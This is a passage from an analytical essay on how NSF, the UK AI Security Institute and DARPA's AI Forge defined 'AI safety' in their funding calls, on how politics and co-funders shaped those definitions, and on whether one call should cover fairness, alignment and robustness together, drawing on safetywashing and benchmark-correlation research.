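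For joint calls, the agreements between the funders may reveal more. NSF's current template, *Memorandum of Intent* (2026), covers joint funding opportunities and leaves the details to separate management plans. If the two sides' representatives cannot settle a disagreement, each side must put the disagreement in writing. The template also includes a warning to partners that freedom of information law may require NSF to disclose what they provide. A researcher could request similar records for the earlier calls, although NSF might withhold confidential business information.

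Even complete records could miss some influence. An NSF official who knows that a company will pay only for certain topics may leave out the others before sending it a draft. The record would then show the company accepting the text unchanged, as matching predicts. Interviews could help detect this influence. NSF hired the research organisations Westat and RAND to evaluate its partnerships with private industry, according to Westat's *Email for Treatment Projects*. One of the first questions in the NSF interview guide for companies is when they became involved relative to the programme's creation and design.

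## Whether government policy explains the definitions better

NSF and the UK AI Security Institute are both government bodies, so their definitions may follow official priorities or current concerns rather than a partner's interests. If so, a new government or policy should change the definition even when the co-funder stays the same. NSF's fairness programme ran through a change of government, from its announcement in March 2019 under Donald Trump to its last call in 2021 under Joe Biden.

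### Fairness under two presidents

The change of president hardly affected the fairness calls, since much of the new wording in 2021 probably dates from the 2020 call, which came before the election.

The federal research plan that NSF cited in 2021 is the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the Trump White House had updated in June 2019. The update can't have prompted the programme, because NSF had required letters of intent for the first call by 10 May, but the original plan, published under Barack Obama in 2016, could have. Both versions have one strategy on AI's ethical, legal and social effects, including fairness, and another on safety and security, including long-term safety, so NSF could have cited the plan to support either of its calls. The plan explains why fairness was an acceptable subject for a federal agency, but not why NSF chose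 it.

Biden's priorities would have led us to expect more calls on fairness. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which lists protection from algorithmic discrimination as one of five principles. By then NSF had stopped inviting fairness proposals, and four months later it published the call on assurance. But safe and effective systems were another of the five principles, so NSF was choosing among subjects that the White House had approved.

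Public concern about AI's dangers after ChatGPT's release does not explain the 2023 call well either. NSF published the call three months after the November 2022 release, but the negotiations with Open Philanthropy had taken a year, so they must have begun well before ChatGPT was released.

### What NSF stopped funding in 2025

Policy had a much more direct effect in Trump's second term. On 18 April 2025, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, announced that projects whose impact is limited to groups defined by protected characteristics, such as race or sex, no longer serve the agency's priorities (NSF, *Updates on Priorities*, 2025). NSF also said it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. A change of director can't explain the reversal, because Panchanathan had led NSF since 2020, including during the last fairness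 call.

The statement still allows some fairness research. Researchers may study people by protected characteristics if doing so is intrinsic to the question, fills an important gap in knowledge and is not about widening participation in science. NSF's example is technology to assist people with disabilities, which resembles part of the University of Illinois project on speech recognition. Researchers studying bail algorithms could also argue that race is intrinsic to their question. But the work must also match agency priorities, so staff can still refuse it.

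NSF enforces the priorities by returning proposals "without review," sometimes after outside experts have written their reviews. A proposal can satisfy every rule in a call and still fail because of a policy published elsewhere. The government can thus narrow a definition without changing the call's text.

NSF also ended existing grants. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency counted 402 cancellations worth $233 million in the first round, according to IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. By 21 May NSF had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, nearly half of them in science education, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*.

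At least one of the 34 fairness awards was among the losses. A University of Connecticut team had won it for Bias Reduction in Medical Information (BRIMI). UConn's *Announcing BRIMI* (2022) describes the project as using AI to detect and mitigate biased health information, particularly where it affects minority groups. Healthcare IT News' *NSF and Amazon award $1M for healthcare AI integrity* puts the award at $392,994. A Connecticut grant for the same amount later appeared on Senator Ted Cruz's list of projects that he said promoted diversity or Marxist propaganda, according to The Daily Campus' *Ted Cruz flagged $2.05 billion in diversity grants* (2025). In April 2025 the project's leader, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, confirmed to Indicator that a grant with a matching description had been terminated, according to its article *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research*.

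The project dealt with both false information and harm to minorities, and either could have been enough for NSF to end the award, so this case does not show that NSF objected to fairness as such. A court later made NSF restore 114 awards, but the order covered researchers at the University of California, so it probably did not help the Connecticut team. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks the cuts, reported that NSF had not updated its public list of terminations since June 2025, so more fairness awards may have ended since then.

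NSF denied having a list of forbidden words. However, Indicator found that one terminated project had "misinformation" in its summary but was producing teaching materials about AI. Researchers who suspect that staff are searching proposals for certain words have good reason to change their vocabulary. The wording of proposals after 2025 may therefore make the research seem to have changed more than it has.

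### AI Forge

America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, recommended a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA was to lead it, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI companies on testing. By June 2026 NSF and DARPA had announced AI Forge, a programme in those three areas, in collaboration with CAISI.

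AI Forge is the closest thing to a new NSF safety call in 2026, and NSF does not appear to have issued one alone. The partners first asked universities to describe what they could do, in a request for information that drew nearly 130 responses, according to DARPA's web page for the programme, *AI Forge*. The LessWrong post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* said that a call for short proposals would follow, with awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year. Teams present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and a governing council chooses the winners, according to GovSignals, the programme's website for participants.

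NSF's 2023 definition excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, but a third of the new agenda is about attacks by "a thinking adversary". Interpretability is now a main area, whereas in 2023 it was something safety might require in some cases. Control covers not only limits on a misaligned system but also verifiable evidence that a model behaves reliably, which is close to assurance, and groundwork for keeping human control over more capable systems.

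The co-funder's priorities could explain much of this. DARPA is a military agency, so it has reason to focus on adversaries. *AI Forge* (2026), its guide for research teams, justifies the programme by the gap between commercial AI and the demands of military missions. But the White House had named the three research areas and the lead agency almost a year earlier, so government policy explains the choice of partner here as well as the definition.

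Although the White House had fixed the outline, leading AI companies could influence the details because their representatives helped turn the three areas into 15 research challenges. Officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies also helped, and the partners plan to revisit the challenges every six months.

NSF said that AI Forge is aligned with the Action Plan, but this is much weaker evidence than the matching list of areas and agencies, because an agency can describe almost any AI programme as serving a broad national plan. NSF said the same about a $100 million investment, made with Capital One and Intel, in research institutes working on subjects such as mental health and materials discovery.

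Parts of the older definitions have survived. NSF's 2026 budget request, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the explainability and robustness of AI-based decisions among the research the agency will support. The purpose of explanations has changed, though, from helping people challenge decisions about themselves (in the fairness programme) to helping operators understand a system (in AI Forge).

### From safety to security in Britain

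The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

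One of the two British calls came before this announcement and the other after it. In October 2024 the UK government presented the systemic grants as a defence against deepfakes, misinformation, cyberattacks and unexpected AI failures, for example in finance. Nine months later it launched the Alignment Project with a promise of "strong national security foundations". The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* also describes alignment as a way to protect citizens from serious risks. The call's reference to threats to "our collective security" fits the new name well.

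The renaming explains the wording of the definitions better than it explains their subject. The government had dropped bias, but bias was never central to the systemic grants, so dropping it can't explain why the institute shifted its focus from society to the model. The government had also stressed criminals and hostile states, yet the Alignment Project is mainly about systems that act against their own developers' wishes. The February announcement fits the institute's Challenge Fund, which covered misuse, better than it fits the Alignment Project.

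The institute's own research is a more likely source of the Alignment Project's definition. In UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the team on autonomous systems aims to ensure that advanced AI systems "either do not attempt to cause catastrophic events or are unable to do so". These two conditions match the Alignment Project's two questions. Discrimination is not among the agenda's six areas of risk, but two of them continue the older interest in society: societal resilience, which includes the effects of widespread deployment, and human influence, which includes manipulation and deception.

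British and American policy moved in the same direction on bias within about two months, which might suggest a common mood in early 2025, but they differed on misinformation. The British institute had planned to award the systemic grants in the month it changed its name, and the winners included a project on AI-enabled disinformation. NSF terminated grants on the same subject in April. According to Indicator, at least two of the cancelled projects dealt with confirming that images and videos are authentic. That work is very close to the British institute's example of systemic safety. Researchers with similar projects gained or lost public money in the same few months depending on their government.

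### Trust as a reason to pay

Governments with quite different priorities have justified this research by arguing that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. NSF and Amazon made much the same argument for fairness.

NSF wrote that its fairness projects would bring "broadened acceptance of AI systems" and help the United States profit from the technology. The British government said in July 2025 that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption - trust". In the AI Forge announcement, NSF linked better research directly to faster adoption, without mentioning trust.

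| Programme | What would make people willing to use AI | Main people to persuade | Promised benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, 2019–2021 | Fair, explainable and accountable systems | Society at large | American growth, health and security |
| Systemic grants, 2024 | Protection from harms such as deepfakes and sudden failures | The British public | Growth and better public services |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Systems that behave as designed | The British public | Growth, skilled jobs and a competitive edge |
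| AI Forge, 2026 | Reliable, understandable and secure systems | Industry and federal agencies | National security |

The argument is a reasonable way to win support from a finance ministry, which may care more about growth than about learning theory. It also gives companies and governments a shared interest in safety research. But a funder can't use it to choose a definition, because almost any improvement in AI might make someone more willing to adopt AI systems.

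A government that wants AI adopted would need to know why people reject it before choosing between definitions. Suppose 100 hospitals have turned down triage software. Of these, 50 fear that it will fail in an emergency, 30 that it will discriminate, 15 that it will leak records and 5 that it will pursue goals of its own. If research on each problem costs the same and would persuade every hospital worried about that problem to adopt the software, the government should pay for robustness research first and alignment research last. That order would be a mistake if the five hospitals had correctly identified the worst danger.

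The argument is also weaker when research produces bad news. If a team proved that a popular alignment method could not work, hospitals would have a good reason to delay using AI. Adoption would slow, even though this is the kind of knowledge a safety fund should produce. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, gave a better reason for the Alignment Project at its launch. He warned that highly capable misaligned systems could act in ways beyond human control, which would be a reason to study them even if everyone were already happy to use AI.

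### Cases that separate policy from co-funder

Government policy and the co-funder's interests often predict the same call text. In 2019, fairness fit both the federal research plans and Amazon's interests. In 2025, a government concerned with security and a company such as Anthropic could both want AI that does what its developers intend. The useful cases for comparing the two explanations are those in which only the policy or only the co-funder changed.

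| Period | Government | Co-funders | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF fairness calls, 2020 to 2021 | New president | Same | Almost the same |
| NSF, 2021 to 2023 | Same president | New | New |
| Systemic grants, May to October 2024 | New governing party | No private money throughout | Same subject |
| British institute, 2024 to 2025 | Same party, new security policy | New | New |
| NSF, 2023 to AI Forge in 2026 | New president, new AI policy | New | New |

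The comparisons from 2020 to 2021 and within 2024 both count against the idea that each government writes its own definition. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the systemic grants at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and Labour opened the call in October, after winning the July election, with the same subject and budget. Between 2021 and 2023, NSF's partner and definition changed while the president stayed the same, which fits the co-funder explanation better. This does not prove that explanation, because NSF's staff also changed.

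The last two comparisons can't show on their own which explanation is better, because all the factors changed at once. The order of events helps with AI Forge, because the White House named the research areas and the agencies in advance. No comparable government document seems to have called for the Alignment Project before the institute designed it.

A new government therefore does not necessarily change the definition. Ministers and presidents seem to leave the choice to their agencies unless they object to a subject, as Trump's administration did in 2025, or order a programme themselves, as it did with AI Forge. At other times, plans that endorse both fairness and safety give agency staff and co-funders wide discretion over the definition.

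Even when a call clearly matches government policy, a company may have influenced it. The White House asked for public comments on the Action Plan in February 2025, and AI companies responded. A company whose suggestion made it into the plan could have affected AI Forge without funding it, and the programme's own records might not show this.

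## Whether one call should cover every meaning of safety

A host with this much discretion could invite research on fairness, assurance, alignment and every other meaning of safety in a single call. Some researchers favor a broad definition because they worry that a narrow one excludes people who work on real harms. Others oppose it because it could let in research that makes AI perform better but does little for safety.

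### The case for a broad definition

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to equating AI safety with preventing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They argue that this could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and lead people who doubt the forecasts of catastrophe to resist safety measures altogether.

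To see what the field studies, the researchers searched two large databases of research on 1 November 2023. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential works. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted images that a classifier gets wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including systems that tamper with their own rewards, and included the papers directly about existential risk.

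The review is good evidence that much safety research has nothing to do with human extinction. It is weaker evidence about the proportion of research on each subject, because "robust" was a search term and "fair" was not. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where a lot of alignment research appears. A funder can't decide what to pay for by counting papers, since a popular subject may need less new money than an unpopular one.

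Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, argue in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) that the prevailing technical agenda is inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. They point out that large AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The immigration algorithm that could only recommend detention is an example of a problem that better engineering would not solve.

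This is a strong argument for funding research on institutions, but not necessarily for funding it through the same call as research on models. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes the *Science* article as calling for more sociotechnical work, which a separate call could fund, as the British systemic grants did. Lazar also helped organise a meeting in November 2023 that brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). They could learn from one another there without competing for the same grants.

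The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) comes closer to a case for a single competition. It recommends judging all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, without drawing "arbitrary distinctions" between them. On this view, a panel would be wrong to reject a promising study of bias just because it is not about alignment. But dividing work among specialists can be reasonable, and a funder needs some way to compare merits across fields.

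### How performance research can pass as safety

Suppose a team proposes to make a model more honest about its uncertainty. One common measure is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Model A is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence. Model B is right 90 per cent of the time and always states 90 per cent. Both are perfectly honest about their uncertainty, but their scores differ:

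A: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

B: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

The team could therefore report a large gain in "safety" just by making its model more accurate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.96 between language models' Brier scores and their accuracy. The correlation was only 0.20 for a measure that isolates the error in stated confidence.

"Safetywashing" is their word for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They say grant applications are one cause, because researchers can describe ordinary performance work in terms that appeal to a safety funder. They do not count how often this happens.

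To test safety benchmarks more widely, Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They then compared the models' order on that score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, without ties,

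ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

For example, five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety have Σ*d*² = 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of very capable systems | QuALITY, GPQA | 0.89, 0.78 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
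| Resistance to common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Lack of bias | Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ Ambiguous | 0.33, 0.29, −0.37 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoidance of flattery | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

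These results do not support limiting a call to a short list of approved harms. Most of the bias benchmarks measured something other than capability, while the alignment and oversight benchmarks largely measured capability. A call limited to alignment could therefore admit more performance research presented as safety research than a call on fairness would. Ren and colleagues instead want to narrow the kind of contribution that counts, much as NSF did in 2023 when it excluded safety gained as a by-product of accuracy. They reason that if a property improves whenever models get better, safety researchers should work on something else.

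A high correlation is stronger evidence against a benchmark score than against the research subject. For example, oversight researchers can use GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to study whether people who don't know the answers can get reliable ones from an AI system, which the system's own score does little to measure. Many projects have no benchmark, including proofs about debate and studies of who is responsible when a hospital's software fails. A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality either, since a test that scored models at random would correlate with nothing.

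### What later measurements found

The models in that study, such as Llama 3, are long out of date. Researchers have since measured some safety properties separately from capability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models lie under pressure and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

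The choice of metric still strongly affects what a safety benchmark measures. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 for a metric that averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 for one that counts only how many safe records the model recognises as safe. On the benchmark's official metric, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 models.

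Other recent work casts doubt on whether "safety" is one property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A single underlying ability explained 47 per cent of the variation in the results, and three explained 77 per cent. One of the three, strictness in refusing requests, was almost unrelated to another that included avoiding common misconceptions.

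In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score from BBQ, a bias benchmark, resembled reasoning benchmarks more than other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

These findings weaken a funder's case for judging all proposals on a single scale of merit more than its case for a call with a broad subject. They also give reviewers good reason to ask teams in any field what their benchmarks measure.

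### The Singapore Consensus as a shared map

In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), groups research by its role in managing a system's risks rather than by type of harm. It has three areas:

- Risk assessment covers how likely and how severe a harm is, including audits, field tests and forecasts.
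- Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it and check that it meets the specification.
- Control covers monitoring and intervention after a system has been built, and extends to society's resilience.

The Singapore Consensus uses "control" much more broadly than the Alignment Project does. An updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), made societal resilience a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

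| Meaning of safety | Place in the 2025 map | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No heading; inequality appears under risk assessment and competing preferences under development | Still no heading |
| Robustness | Development | None |
| Assurance | Development, especially the checking of specifications | None |
| Alignment | Mainly development, with oversight of very capable systems under control | None |
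| Systemic AI safety | Split between risk assessment and control | Resilience becomes an area of its own |
| Multi-agent safety | Mainly a topic in testing, under development | Also a heading under development, and infrastructure for agents under resilience |

The map shows that assurance and alignment can both be parts of one engineering process. It is much less useful for fairness. Treating discrimination as a matter of competing preferences suggests that the people involved merely disagree, when one group may be wrongly jailed more often than another. The 2026 edition partly acknowledges this problem by warning against "pluralism washing", in which technical ways of balancing opinions distract from systematic bias and inequalities of power.

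Both editions of the map concentrate on general-purpose AI and leave out policy research, and the 2026 edition explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Many of the projects NSF funded in 2023 would therefore fall outside it. Leaving out policy research is awkward because the 2026 edition concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Lazar and Nelson made a similar argument.

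The map isn't independent of the funders either. It drew on research agendas from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, and staff from Schmidt Sciences and ARIA contributed as individuals. A host could use it to check for gaps, but it doesn't cover how to divide a budget.

### One budget for several subjects

Suppose a call funds 20 grants. If 100 alignment teams apply, one in five will succeed. If the host adds four more subjects but no more grants, and each new subject attracts another 100 teams, only one in 25 will succeed. If each application takes 15 working days, applicants together spend 75 days for each grant awarded under the narrow call and 375 under the broad one.

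The broad call's success rate is lower because the budget is fixed. With £50 million, it would have the same rate as the narrow one. The real calls fit this explanation, since the deliberately broad systemic grants funded at most 6.7 per cent of applications and the narrower Alignment Project at most 7.5 per cent. Without the money that arrived later, the Alignment Project's rate would have been about 4 per cent.

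The problem of comparing unlike proposals is harder to fix with money. A host might receive 100 fairness proposals and 100 alignment proposals of equal quality, and have specialists in each field score their own. Suppose scores in both fields follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, but the fairness reviewers score one point higher on average. If the host funds the 20 highest-scoring proposals, about 17 grants will go to fairness and three to alignment.

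The host could correct for this by ranking each proposal only against others in its field, which would give each field about ten grants. But that would fix equal shares in advance, when the competition was supposed to determine how much each field deserves. Mixed panels could score all the proposals on one scale, but a learning theorist may be a poor judge of a study of bail decisions.

A broad call may still fund no work on a neglected topic, although its supporters can fairly say that a narrow call excludes subjects its host has overlooked. If five of 200 proposals concern a neglected topic and each has a one in ten chance of funding, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five is funded. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes the assessment of AI's effects on society as greatly under-emphasised. A call on that subject alone would support it more reliably than a general call that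 also admitted it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's own figures add to this concern. If grant applications followed the pattern of the papers they found, the largest group would be on robustness to noise and outliers. Some of that work prevents serious accidents, but it is also close to the ordinary performance research that critics of a broad label want to exclude.

A host can fund work on many kinds of harm and still be strict about what counts as a contribution. It could require teams that propose a new training method to show that the method makes a model safer than others of equal capability. Ren and colleagues doubt that informal norms of this kind last, because researchers can ignore them, but a host can refuse to fund those who do. The comparison would need many models. Wang and colleagues at first saw a strong trade-off between two safety scores across seven models (a correlation of −0.64),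 but it vanished across 18 (0.02). A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so an applicant free to choose the models could produce almost any result.

As a compromise, a host could divide one call into separate tracks, each with its own budget, reviewers and relevance criteria. Fairness researchers would not compete directly with alignment theorists, but the host would still have to decide how much money each track should get.

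### Evidence that would favour each side

A host could test the case for a broad call by sending the same proposals to a mixed panel and to panels of specialists. If reviewers from different fields ranked the proposals similarly, the main practical objection to a broad call would be weak. It would be weaker still if the mixed panel chose good projects that each specialist panel had rejected as outside its field. If the rankings depended mostly on the reviewers' disciplines, separate calls would be fairer.

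Funders could also check for safetywashing by testing the methods they funded on models of equal capability. Suppose the safety gains disappeared in 40 per cent of projects from broad calls and 10 per cent from narrow ones. That would support the critics, provided the projects were otherwise similar. Equal rates would suggest that the problem is how reviewers judge contributions rather than the breadth of the call.

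Investigations of actual harm would help test Lazar and Nelson's argument. If most of the serious incidents came from companies ignoring known safeguards or institutions using working systems badly, a purely technical call would miss the main causes. The case for concentrating a limited budget on technical research would be much stronger if most came from failures that no existing method could have prevented.
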